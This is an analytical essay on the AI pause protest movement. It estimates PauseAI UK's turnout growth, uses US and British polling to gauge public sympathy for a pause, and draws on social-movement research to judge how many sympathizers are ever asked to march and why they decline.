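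The commenter objected mainly to the end of the series. Counting only people who came to ask for a pause, the commenter listed the turnouts as 20, 20, 40 and 150, and did not see a clear exponential. With 150 as the last figure, the doubling time since November 2023 rises to 9.6 months. Growth is also uneven, as turnout stayed flat for six months, doubled over the next 13, and nearly quadrupled in the eight after that.

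However, the 40 seems to be the figure for the DeepMind protest, which the same commenter had earlier estimated at about 75. Using 75, attendance doubled about every seven months from May 2024 to June 2025, then doubled again in the eight months to February. That is close to what PauseAI UK claimed, even with the February count halved. The criticism is still fair in that a few rough numbers can't distinguish steady exponential growth from flat attendance followed by two large protests.

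Miller called the comments "basically valid" and said he hadn't meant people to take seven months seriously as a specific number. In his view, the chart shows that the protests are growing at an increasing rate. He added that sign-ups for the February march, which were for PauseAI alone, show a similar trend.

His press statement on the day of that march was bolder: "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." The group's own record includes at least one exception, a February 2025 protest with surprisingly low turnout. Miller said he had been busy and had put far less work into organizing it, and that attendance always depends strongly on the amount of organizing work.

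The reason turnout has grown matters more than the exact doubling time, because PauseAI UK's strategy assumes that protests will grow as AI improves and worries more people. If turnout instead mostly follows organizers' effort, attendance will keep doubling only if that effort grows too. Miller said about 20 volunteers were helping behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when prompted. At the February march, those regulars could have made up half or more of the people there for a pause.

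The November march was the first real test of PauseAI UK's claim because it took place after the group had made it. At one doubling every seven months, a crowd of 300 in February would have become about 710 by November 21, and a crowd of 150 would have become about 360. The group had also aimed to at least double the size of the February march at its next big protest. Whether the November march passed either test depends on which crowd counts one believes, as the doubling times in this table show.

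| February crowd | 300 in November | 500 in November | 1,000 in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (pause supporters only) | 8.7 months | 5.0 months | 3.2 months |
| 300 (everyone) | no growth | 11.9 months | 5.0 months |

The first row is probably the fairer comparison because, according to press reports, PauseAI UK organized the November march without Pull the Plug, though some of Pull the Plug's supporters presumably came anyway. By that comparison, the number of pause supporters in London at least doubled in under nine months, which is fast growth and roughly in line with the claim.

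San Francisco doesn't fit the pattern. If AI progress were driving turnout, the crowd of 150 to 200 in March should have grown to about 325 to 435 by mid-November. About 150 people came on November 14, despite a summer and autumn full of frightening news about AI. The claim was only about PauseAI UK's own protests, so the San Francisco turnout doesn't refute it, but it makes it less likely that worry about AI is enough to draw a large crowd without a lot of organizing.

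Even if turnout kept doubling steadily, a mass movement would take years to build. PauseAI UK has described a future march of a million people in Westminster. Starting from 300 marchers and doubling every seven months, turnout would reach that size at the end of 2032. Starting from 150 and doubling every 9.6 months, it would do so in 2036. The group doesn't expect to get there by steady growth alone. In its scenario, a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms millions of people, and PauseAI UK immediately calls a march. The commenter calculated that the trend would bring out only about 10,000 people by early 2029, so a disaster then would have to multiply the crowd by a hundred to reach a million.

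## How many people sympathize with a pause on advanced AI?

About half of adults in the United States and Britain choose a pause on AI development when a poll offers that option. Some had probably never considered the idea, and others would be content with slower development. A reasonable middle estimate is therefore that 35% of American adults and 40% of British adults sympathize with the AI pause movement.

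Polls about AI measure at least four things that news reports often confuse. The first is general worry, which can be about anything from lost jobs to fake photographs. The second is the belief that AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, such as human extinction. The third is opinion about what companies and governments should do, such as support for a pause or for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The fourth is priority, meaning whether a person ranks AI among the most important issues.

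People count as sympathizers only if they support a pause, whatever else they believe about AI. An illustrator may want a pause without expecting extinction, while someone who fears extinction may oppose a pause because they think China would keep developing advanced AI.

### General worry

In a NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%). A quarter of respondents thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. This is one of the better polls, as it used a probability-based panel, which recruits people by random selection instead of letting them volunteer. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

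Worry looks a little less widespread when pollsters ask about feelings. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens, between March 31 and April 2, which words described how they felt about advances in AI. Respondents could pick more than one, and 54% chose "cautious," 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical." Someone who uses AI every day and checks its answers could also choose "cautious."

Ipsos interviewed 2,545 American adults from another probability-based panel on October 9–13 for ABC News and The Washington Post. The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Of the respondents, 57% said AI is bad for society, but only 17% called it extremely bad, and half said it was good for them personally.

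The polling firm Opinium surveyed the British public for King's College London on April 16–22, 2026. Seven in ten people worried about AI's economic impact, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Fewer people, 41%, said they were afraid of AI, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, and 48% said they would rather avoid it.

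Much of this worry has little to do with human extinction, the movement's main concern. When Ipsos asked Americans about possible consequences of AI's growth, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. Extinction came last, at 33%. Two thirds also opposed building new data centers, which makes that cause more popular than a pause.

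### Belief in a serious risk of catastrophe

The share of people who believe AI poses a serious risk depends heavily on what counts as serious. The 33% in the Ipsos poll includes only people who called the risk of extinction "high". 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did so.

Public First used a lower threshold in its September 13–15 poll for Politico, which surveyed more than 2,000 adults online in each of six countries. Nearly two thirds of respondents in the United States, Britain, France and Canada saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Digi24's Romanian report on the poll, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally").

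Much of the French total comes from people who see only a moderate risk. In Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* ("A majority of French people see a real risk of the destruction of humanity"), 12.2% of respondents considered the destruction of humanity almost certain, 23.5% saw a substantial risk, and 26.6% saw a moderate risk. Without the "moderate" group, the total falls from 62% to 36%, close to the American 33%. The British total was similar to the French one, so about a third of Britons probably see a high risk too.

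American liberals account for most of the recent growth in worry about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the shares were 61% and 44%.

### Support for a pause or a ban

Public First also asked respondents whether AI is already good enough and its further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of the significant benefits it could bring. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Digi24 puts the share across the six countries, including the United States, at about half. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue.

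Opinium asked a somewhat different question for the British radio station LBC in September. It found that 37% of British adults thought development of the most powerful systems should pause until stronger safeguards are in place, and another 18% thought it should stop altogether, for a total of 55%. The 18% come closest to supporting a permanent ban, which is a stronger demand than a conditional pause. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* gives no sample size, so the poll deserves less weight than Public First's.

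These results seem to conflict with the CBS News survey of Americans, in which very few people wanted AI development to stop completely. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS on September 16–18, a day after Public First finished. The answer options probably explain the difference. Public First offered Americans a pause or continued development, while CBS News let them say that AI should slow down. Some people who prefer a pause to continued development would presumably prefer a slowdown to both.

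Advocates have paid for some of the polls that campaigners quote. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll in October 2025 in which nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Even if that figure is accurate, support for slower development is much broader than support for a pause.

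The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on June 10–11 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Likely voters are usually older and more interested in politics than other adults, so the results don't carry over directly to the whole population.

Polls by organizations without a stake in the issue also show that regulation is more popular than a pause. Two thirds of Americans told Ipsos that the federal government is doing too little to regulate AI, and 69% of Britons told Opinium they wanted more regulation. Counting all these people as sympathizers would overstate the mobilization potential by roughly 30 percentage points in each country, based on the middle estimates of 35% for the US and 40% for the UK.

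| Measure | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% (Labow) | |
| Afraid of AI | | 41% (ITPro) |
| Wants more regulation | about 67% (The Pulse of NH) | 69% (LBC) |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | nearly two thirds (Digi24) | nearly two thirds (Digi24) |
| Wants a pause | about half (Digi24) | 51% (Digi24); 55% with a complete stop (LBC) |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% (The Pulse of NH) | |

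In the United States, 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast, about half want a pause, and a third see a high risk of extinction. The smaller groups may not fall entirely within the larger ones. At least a sixth of adults want a pause without seeing a high risk of extinction, perhaps because they are worried about jobs, schools or hacking.

The separate percentages also don't show exactly how many people hold two views at once. In France, 62.3% of adults saw at least a moderate risk and 48.3% wanted a pause, so the share who held both views could be anywhere from 10.6% to 48.3%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The true figure is probably near the upper end, since people who see a danger are more likely to want a pause, but confirming this would require a table that crosses the two answers.

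### Priority, and what people do about their worry

Pollsters usually measure priority by asking people to name the country's most important issue, without giving them a list. Far fewer people would probably name AI than support a pause, because respondents name only one or two issues and AI would compete with prices, health care and immigration. A sympathizer who ranks AI tenth is unlikely to attend a protest about it.

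"Priority" also has another meaning in AI polls. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. They were ranking one goal of AI policy against others, such as promoting innovation, so someone who rarely thinks about AI could easily give the same answer.

In polls that record how strongly people feel, the most intense views came from the 17% of Americans who called AI extremely bad for society and the 18% of Britons who wanted development of the most powerful systems to stop altogether. Neither group has said that AI matters more to them than other issues, but people who would rank it first are probably more common in these groups than among the rest of the public.

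Almost one in four Britons told Opinium in September that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, though most of them had only cut down. In July, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that 42% of people deliberately limited their use, largely over privacy and security. These figures are a poor guide to how many people would go to a march, because using a chatbot less takes little effort and people can do it without being invited.

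Organizers can't tell from the percentages above how many people would attend a protest, write to a representative or join a group. Each would have to be measured separately, and survey answers would overstate participation, because people say they will take part more often than they do.

### How a question can create support

Some survey respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, out of politeness or to finish quickly. Researchers call this agreement bias. A pollster can detect it by asking half the sample whether they agree that governments should pause AI development, and the other half whether they agree that development should continue. If 60% agree with the first statement and 50% with the second, the total is 110%, which suggests that at least 10% of people would have agreed with both.

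Public First avoided most of this problem by making people choose between two positions, but its wording may still have affected the result. The pause option included a reason, that AI is already good enough, which could attract people who simply see no need for a better chatbot. Respondents also didn't have to consider how long a pause would last, who would enforce it, or what it would cost.

It is harder to correct for respondents who haven't thought about the issue before. A person who has never considered a pause can still quickly choose one, because pausing something risky sounds sensible. The answer is sincere, but it may change when a friend mentions competition with China or a possible cure for cancer. Pollsters can reduce the problem by making "don't know" a prominent option, or by first asking whether respondents have heard of the proposal.

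Many people seem to lack settled views on AI. In the King's College London survey, 24% of Britons thought AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed, leaving 37% who did neither. King's College London (2026) describes many people as unsure or undecided. When YouGov asked Britons in May about a tax on work done by AI, 47% supported it and 20% opposed it, so a third took neither side. In an August 2025 poll of 1,128 adult American citizens, YouGov (2025) found that 19% didn't know whether AI's benefits to society outweighed its drawbacks. Experience with AI also varies a lot, and in March 27% of Americans volunteered that they had never used AI tools (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

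Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, argues that the public "has already made up its mind on AI". Its evidence is that people in different demographic groups gave broadly similar answers and strongly favored more active regulation. The argument is fair for regulation in general but weaker for a pause, since people can firmly believe that somebody should control AI companies without having a view on whether those companies should stop training larger models.

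### Does support persist across wordings?

Three different poll questions in Britain gave results within four points of each other, which suggests that the wording of one question did not create the support. Public First found 51% for a pause, and Opinium found 55% for either a pause until safeguards improve or a complete stop. When Public First asked whether people would accept their country falling behind in AI if that meant a more responsible and safer approach, about 53% of Britons said yes.

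Support is less steady elsewhere. In France, 48.3% supported a pause, but 42.6% would accept a national delay and 40.2% opposed one. Among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Nearly half of these voters also said that the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("People want to slow AI development"), a Ukrainian report on the poll. Someone could hold both views if they imagined a pause that applied to every country. PauseAI proposes that kind of pause, so these voters might be more likely to support a treaty than a national pause.

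The three British results agree, though the questions were all asked in the same month and all let people express a general preference for caution. The results show that about half of Britons lean toward caution when they have to choose, but not that the same people would pick a pause each time.

Trends over time are better evidence that opinions about AI aren't random. Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI in March 2026, up from 69% in April 2025. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points over the same period, to 55%. People who answer at random don't all drift in the same direction. The gap between liberals and conservatives is also widening, which suggests that people are responding to politics.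 Trump, for example, has called the extinction warnings a "hoax". But people who take their views from a politician may answer consistently and still know very little about the subject.

### Have the warnings of summer 2026 changed opinion?

Polls from September and October followed an unusual run of alarming news. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the big American AI companies signed a letter calling for international coordination and a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest on September 8. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed the call to slow down, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Public First began its survey almost immediately afterwards, so its results may reflect support for a pause near a temporary peak.

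American opinion had turned against AI before then. In May, a YouGov headline quoted in *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast* (Weinstein, 2026) already reported that a majority held that view and that AI pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one. Some measures were no higher after the summer than before it. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with two thirds in an October Ipsos poll. Different pollsters and answer options could explain the drop, but there is no sign of a large increase.

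In Britain the warnings seem to have had more effect. YouGov headlined its September article *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, and the Opinium respondents who had cut down on AI gave the warnings as their reason. Without a British poll from the spring that asked the same pause question, we can't tell how much of the 51% is new.

The American majority formed before the summer's alarm, so it is less likely to disappear when the news improves. But if most of the worried people were already worried in the spring, the summer's news gave organizers a better occasion to invite them without adding many more people to invite. That would fit with the San Francisco marches, which didn't grow between July and November.

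### Low, middle and high estimates

The high estimates take the poll answers at face value. They are about 50% for the United States, from the Public First survey, and 55% for Britain, the share who chose a pause or a complete stop in the Opinium poll.

The middle estimates remove people who probably had no view until the pollster asked. In Britain, 51% chose a pause and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue, so between 9% and 18% chose neither. The midpoint is about 14%. If a third of Britons have no settled view on a pause, as with the tax on AI, then another 19% had no settled view but picked an answer anyway. If half of them picked a pause, settled support is:

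51% − (19% ÷ 2) ≈ 41%

That rounds to 40%, but the figure depends a good deal on how we assume these people split. If all of them picked a pause because it sounded like the safer answer, settled support would be only 32%.

The same correction lowers the American figure from 50% to about 40%. A small further deduction is justified because the CBS News result shows that many Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop. Subtracting another five points, which is a guess, gives a middle estimate of 35%. Some British supporters would surely prefer a slowdown too, but there is less evidence for a further deduction in Britain because respondents there gave similar answers to Opinium's more specific question.

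The low estimates count only people who want a pause and also see a high risk of extinction. They leave out people who want a pause because of jobs or schools, who are also sympathizers by definition. The people they count have the strongest reason to keep their opinion after hearing a counterargument. A third of Americans see a high risk, and if three quarters of them want a pause, the overlap is 25%. Using the French figure of 36% for Britain gives 27%, but these estimates are too rough to show a difference between the two countries. A poll that published the overlap would replace the assumption of three quarters.

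| Country | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Britain | 25% | 40% | 55% |

All six figures refer to a pause in general, because the surveys didn't describe a binding international treaty. Some people who like the idea of a pause would reject a treaty that limits their own government, while others would support a pause only if it bound China as well. It isn't clear which group is larger.

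## How many sympathizers are ever asked to join a protest?

Perhaps one in 10,000 British sympathizers gets a personal request to attend a given AI pause protest. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so if 40% of them sympathize, the movement has 22 million potential protesters. PauseAI UK has about 100 volunteers it can count on to turn up. Many more sympathizers presumably see a post or news report about a march, but research on protest suggests that this is much less effective at getting people to attend than a request from someone they know.

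### Why people wait for a request

People can learn about a march from a poster. A friend who invites them along also vouches for the organizers, is slightly awkward to turn down, and provides company, which matters because very few people go to protests alone.

Asking is risky for the friend too. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, point out that the person asked may disagree with the cause or think less of the friend for bringing it up. People therefore tend to ask those whose politics they already know, such as close friends, family, and fellow members of a union or church.

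In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson argued for studying personal ties at a time when researchers mostly explained recruitment by people's psychology and motives. They compared how people had joined a range of religious and political movements and found that most had come through someone they already knew. The Hare Krishna movement was an exception. Its members had largely cut their ties with outsiders, so they approached strangers in public places. AI pause volunteers are less isolated, but they could face a milder version of the same problem. If a volunteer's friends mostly work on AI safety, she will mostly be asking people who already know about the march.

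Figures on how members joined don't show how many invited friends said no. *Process and Protest* (Schussman and Soule, 2005) used a large 1990 survey of American adults, including people who hadn't protested, to test three explanations of why some people protest. These were biographical availability, meaning freedom from work and family duties; political engagement, such as interest in politics; and structural availability, meaning the contacts and memberships through which a person might be asked to protest. The study used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of protesting when the other factors stayed the same.

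Being asked to protest was the strongest predictor of protesting. Membership in organizations seemed to matter only indirectly, because members are asked more often. This evidence suggests that a union helps a movement mainly because its members ask each other to take part.

Several other studies also find that being asked matters a lot, but they are not all independent. Walgrave and Wouters note that six of the studies they cite, including Schussman and Soule's, use data from the same 1990 survey.

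### Who does the asking

To study the people who ask others to protest, Walgrave and Wouters used surveys from 48 European demonstrations between 2009 and 2011, on subjects from budget cuts to climate change. At each one, senior researchers counted off rows and chose which marchers got a questionnaire, so that interviewers couldn't pick people who looked friendly. About a third of the marchers who received one mailed it back, giving 7,490 usable replies. Marchers ticked which kinds of people had asked them to come and which kinds they had asked in turn.

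At least 4,417 of the marchers surveyed, or 59%, named someone who had asked them to join. The rest either came without being asked or left a relevant question blank, so up to about two in five may have come on their own initiative, even at large, well-organized demonstrations.

Of the 4,417, a quarter had asked nobody else to join and another third had asked only one kind of person, such as friends or colleagues. The average was 1.5 kinds. Someone who asked ten friends and nobody else counts as one, because the researchers didn't count individuals. Marchers mostly asked partners, family and friends. They also tended to ask the same kind of people who had asked them, so someone asked by a colleague usually asked other colleagues.

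Walgrave and Wouters found that people asked to protest by their partner or family went on to ask fewer kinds of people than those asked by an acquaintance or a fellow member of an organization. On a five-point scale of closeness, each step toward the closest tie lowered the average by 0.14 kinds. That makes a difference of nearly 0.6 between the two ends of the scale, which is large next to an average of 1.5. Walgrave and Wouters suggest that people who already have good company for the day have little reason to look for more, but they concede that people asked by acquaintances may simply know more people.

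People who had decided early to go also asked more kinds of people, partly because they were keener and partly because they had more time to ask. This is a reason for organizers to announce the date of a march well in advance.

Close ties have a different advantage, in that people who join through them tend to be more active. In *Socialization, Connection, and the Structure/Agency Gap*, Passy surveyed 646 members of the Bern Declaration, a Swiss group concerned with issues such as development aid and human rights. Of these, 79% had joined through their networks, 35% through organizations such as churches and 44% through informal contacts. Members who joined through a close friend were more active than others, and those who joined through one of the group's core activists were the most active.

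Family was a weaker route into active membership. One member told Passy that she had joined because her little brother asked if she wanted to. "Obviously, I wasn't going to say no," she said. She paid her fees and did little else. Acquaintances made no clear difference to how active a member became.

I think these findings are compatible. A close friend's request probably does more to turn someone into a committed volunteer, while an acquaintance's request is more likely to reach new circles. If so, a group that wants a large crowd on one Saturday should recruit through acquaintances, and a group that needs people to run local branches should recruit through friends. The comparison is rough, because Passy studied membership in an organization and Walgrave and Wouters studied marches.

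### Would they have come anyway?

Activists tend to ask the people most likely to say yes, some of whom would have come anyway. Walgrave and Wouters credit this point to Lim (2010), who found that requests still had a significant effect after accounting for it, but a smaller one than earlier studies had claimed.

A made-up example shows how misleading the simple comparison can be. Suppose a town has 200 keen sympathizers and 800 lukewarm ones. A keen sympathizer has a 20% chance of marching if not asked and a 30% chance if asked. For a lukewarm sympathizer, the chances are 1% and 3%. Organizers ask 150 of the keen sympathizers and 50 of the lukewarm ones.

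| Group | People | Expected marchers | Expected marchers if nobody had asked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, got a request | 150 | 45 | 30 |
| Lukewarm, got a request | 50 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Keen, no request | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Lukewarm, no request | 750 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The requests raised turnout from 48 to 64, an increase of a third. A survey after the march would find that 23% of the people who got a request had marched, against 2% of everyone else. Treating that gap as the effect of the requests would wrongly imply that a request makes people about ten times as likely to come.

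If the organizers then asked the other 800 people, they would gain 20 more marchers, or 2.5 for every 100 requests, compared with 8 per 100 for the first 200. So even if the objection is right, further requests would still add marchers, but a movement shouldn't expect its turnout to double when it doubles the number of people it asks.

Regression removes part of this problem, because Schussman and Soule could compare people with similar levels of political interest. But they couldn't adjust for things a friend would know that the survey didn't record, such as who had recently complained about the issue. Walgrave and Wouters's data can't fill this gap, because they surveyed only people who had attended a protest.

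### How many people the pause groups can reach

PauseAI doesn't seem to publish how many people it invites to protests, or the size of its mailing list. da Rui and Fournes write that they had no way of tracking participation until this year, when PauseAI began using Activoice, a tool that helps people email their representatives. The first Activoice campaign, around the AI summit in India, produced thousands of emails in 14 countries. Those emails show some willingness to spend a minute on the cause, but not how many people heard about a march.

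PauseAI's resources give a rough idea of how many people it can reach. When da Rui and Fournes wrote their account in mid-2026, the group had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than 15 countries. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, before sign-ups rose that September. PauseAI UK's budget of about £100,000 a year is less than half a penny per British sympathizer. Da Rui and Fournes plan to run paid campaigns only if their funding reaches about $3.5 million a year, so for now the group relies on press coverage, social media and its volunteers.

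PauseAI US, which these figures leave out, had about 30 local groups in 2026 and hoped to reach about 75 within the year, according to someone who attended its conference in Washington. If 35% of American adults sympathize with a pause, there are over 90 million sympathizers, or about three million for each local group.

For Britain we can make a more specific estimate, using Joseph Miller's figure of about 100 reliable volunteers for PauseAI UK. Suppose each of them asks 20 acquaintances to the next march, and that all 2,000 acquaintances are different people who already sympathize. The share of sympathizers who get a personal request is then:

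2,000 ÷ 22,000,000 ≈ 0.009%

That is one sympathizer in 11,000. The assumptions are generous, because volunteers in the same group share friends and many of those friends won't sympathize. If 40% of the 2,000 people asked are sympathizers, as in the general population, only one sympathizer in 27,500 is asked. With the low estimate of sympathizers, 25% of adults, the original figure would be about one in 7,000. Neither change makes much difference to the conclusion that very few sympathizers are asked.

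Counting sympathizers in Aberdeen may be unfair when the march is in London. London has about seven million adults, so it has around 2.8 million sympathizers if Londoners sympathize at the same rate as everyone else. If all 2,000 requests went to Londoners, they would reach only one sympathizer in 1,400.

Event sign-ups offer a rough check. A commenter responding to Miller counted 227 sign-ups on PauseAI's page for the London march of February 2026. The page recorded only people who accepted, so more people must have seen an invitation, perhaps many more. If one in ten of those who saw it signed up, about 2,300 people saw it. If one in 100 did, the total was about 23,000, or 0.1% of British sympathizers.

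| Assumption | Sympathizers reached | Share of British sympathizers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 volunteers ask 20 people each | 2,000 | 0.009% |
| One in ten who saw PauseAI's invitation signed up | 2,300 | 0.01% |
| One in 100 who saw it signed up | 23,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 volunteers ask 20 people each | 200,000 | 0.9% |

The last row reflects PauseAI UK's ambition. In one of the futures it describes, 10,000 dedicated volunteers press politicians on AI policy. Even a group that size, a hundred times larger than today's, would personally ask fewer than one sympathizer in 100 unless each member asked far more than 20 people.

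The table leaves out people who learned about a march from the news or from an account they follow on social media. They probably outnumber everyone in the first three rows. But much of the press coverage of a march appears too late to bring anyone to it, and followers can live anywhere in the world. Walgrave and Wouters count only a request as an attempt to recruit. By that definition, the invitation rate in Britain is around a hundredth of a percent. If hearing about a march counts as an invitation, the rate could be a few percent, but I know of no poll that measures this.

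By either definition, the movement is far behind the organization that formed after the Three Mile Island accident. About two thirds of local sympathizers knew about that organization and had received an invitation. It only had to cover the area around one power plant, while a pause group recruits from an entire country, where its sympathizers share no street or workplace.

### Can requests spread on their own?

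The estimate so far counts only one round of asking. Some of the 2,000 would ask others, and Walgrave and Wouters argue that large demonstrations depend on such chains, because otherwise only a movement's members and their direct contacts would come.

How far a chain of requests goes depends on how many new marchers each marcher brings. Suppose one in 20 people says yes. The 2,000 requests then bring 100 new marchers. If each of them asks five people, 25 more come, then about six, and the chain dies out after adding about 33 people to the first 100. To keep the chain going, each newcomer would have to ask at least 20 people, as many as the committed volunteers ask. That seems unlikely, since a quarter of the marchers who had been asked to come asked nobody else. Newcomers would need to ask fewer people if more said yes, so the later rounds depend on how willing sympathizers are as well as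 on how many requests they get.

A movement can reach sympathizers faster by persuading the leaders of existing organizations, such as unions or churches, because it can then reach all their members at once. Sociologists call this bloc recruitment. At the national rate, a union with 100,000 members would have about 40,000 sympathizers, 20 times as many people as PauseAI UK's 100 volunteers could ask in the example. A request in the union's newsletter is much weaker than one from a friend, but members who see it can then ask each other.

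The pause movement has begun to work with other organizations. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI France brought in six partners for a campaign about AI and jobs, with demonstrations in three cities. But partners bring their own priorities. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on their account, estimated that about half of the people who join the Australian group care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. Recruiting through unions would probably raise that share, which is a problem if the new marchers don't want a pause.

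### Volunteers who train volunteers

PauseAI's main remedy for its small size is what da Rui and Fournes call "recursive organising", in which leaders of local groups are supposed to teach members to do the work, rather than do everything themselves, and help the best of them lead in turn. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter keeps it going if its leader moves away.

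Da Rui and Fournes refer to Hahrie Han's book *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) for the distinction behind this. Mobilizing means getting people to turn out for a particular action. Organizing means developing members' ability to do the work themselves, including the work of recruiting others. An email to 5,000 people about Saturday's march is mobilizing. Teaching one newcomer to run meetings is organizing, and she may be the only person it adds to Saturday's march, but she could bring ten people to the next one. (Han's "mobilizing" is narrower than the sociologists' "action mobilization", which covers both kinds of work.)

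If sympathizers stay home mainly because nobody invites them, the case for organizing gets stronger. The number of people a group can ask in person depends on how many active members it has, and an email helps with that only if some of its readers become active. Da Rui and Fournes also argue that people take a demanding public stand only after repeated contact with several people they trust, whereas small actions can spread through looser ties. Passy found broadly the same thing, although it's unclear whether an afternoon's march counts as a demanding stand or a small action.

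There is some evidence that the training works. About 80 people from 15 countries attended PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium. PauseAI France had more than 100 paying members by the middle of the year and had launched ten local groups since December. These are the group's own figures, from a fundraising appeal. Nobody seems to have measured whether the new groups bring more people to protests.

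The method is also fragile when groups are small. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters sometimes collapsed because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away. They describe the chapters' early growth as a bit of a random walk.

They think PauseAI lacks the capacity to train newcomers, and the money to build that capacity, more than it lacks willing people. The federation as a whole gets applicants faster than it can take them in, though some chapters have room. Even if it took in all 200 applicants a month, it would gain 2,400 people a year, or about 160 for each of 15 countries. If Britain got an equal share and everyone stayed, PauseAI UK's 100 reliable volunteers would more than double in a year, but they would still be far short of 10,000.

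If each volunteer instead trained one more every seven months, matching the pace at which PauseAI UK says its protests have grown, 100 would become 10,000 in just under four years. Miller has estimated a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the world with the staff and funding the group had in the spring, and around 50% with ten staff. He was counting as a volunteer anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests. I'd treat both estimates as rough guesses, but the gap between them shows how much he thinks paid organizers matter.

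### Does more work bring more people?

Miller's remark that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organizing also suggests that invitations matter, since inviting people is a large part of that work. We would expect attendance to depend on organizing in this way if most sympathizers stay home because nobody asks them.

It can't prove the point, though, because Miller may work hardest on the protests he expects to be big, for example after alarming news or when another group is helping, as Pull the Plug did in February 2026. The news or the other group's help would then explain both his effort and the turnout. PauseAI UK had held only a handful of sizable protests when he said this, and he gave no record of his hours to compare with attendance.

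Even if the extra work does bring extra people, invitations may not be the reason. Organizers also book speakers, which may make sympathizers more eager to come, and arrange transport, which removes a barrier. To separate these effects, PauseAI UK would have to record whom it asked and who came. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI is setting up a database to log contacts and responses, which could eventually provide that record. It would settle Lim's objection only if volunteers phoned people from a list at random, because otherwise they would start with the ones they expected to say yes.

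## Why do people who are asked not want to go?

A sympathizer who is invited to a march still has to decide whether to go. Klandermans argued in *Mobilization and participation* (1984) that people weigh what they expect to gain and lose by taking part, and that these expectations depend heavily on what they think other people will do.

### Value and expectation

Klandermans started from expectancy-value theory, a psychological theory that people choose an action based on how much they want its result and how likely they think that result is. Someone who badly wants a pay rise but is sure a strike won't bring one has little reason to strike.

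He distinguished three motives. The collective motive is the value of the goal multiplied by the person's belief that the protest will help achieve it. The social motive is how the person expects friends, family and colleagues to react, weighted by how much those reactions matter. The reward motive covers everything else that the person expects to gain or lose, such as an interesting day out or a lost Saturday. Adding them gives:

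willingness = (value of the goal × belief that protest achieves it) + (expected reactions × their importance) + (personal rewards − personal costs)

The belief in the first term requires people to think that enough others will come, that a crowd of that size could succeed, and that their own presence adds something. Olson's argument applies to the last part, since a person who expects a huge crowd may conclude that it can succeed without them.

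Klandermans tested the theory by following a Dutch trade union campaign during the 1979 pay negotiations, and the results supported it. Union members have a fairly clear idea of what a strike can win because unions negotiate repeatedly. No government has ever agreed to halt the development of a technology because of marches like PauseAI's, so sympathizers have much less to base their expectations on.

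The collective motive is the value a person places on a pause multiplied by her belief that the march will bring one about, so a very low belief makes the motive small even when the value is very high. Suppose a teacher is frightened of advanced AI and rates a pause at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a march will be large enough for ministers to notice, and a 10% chance that they would then secure a pause. Her belief that the march will work is therefore 2%, and her collective motive is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. She expects some teasing from friends, which counts as −1, and a tiring Saturday only partly made up for by interesting company, which also counts as −1. Her total is −1.82, and she would go only if it were above zero, so she stays at home.

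| The teacher's situation | Collective | Social | Personal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.18 | −1 | −1 | −1.82 |
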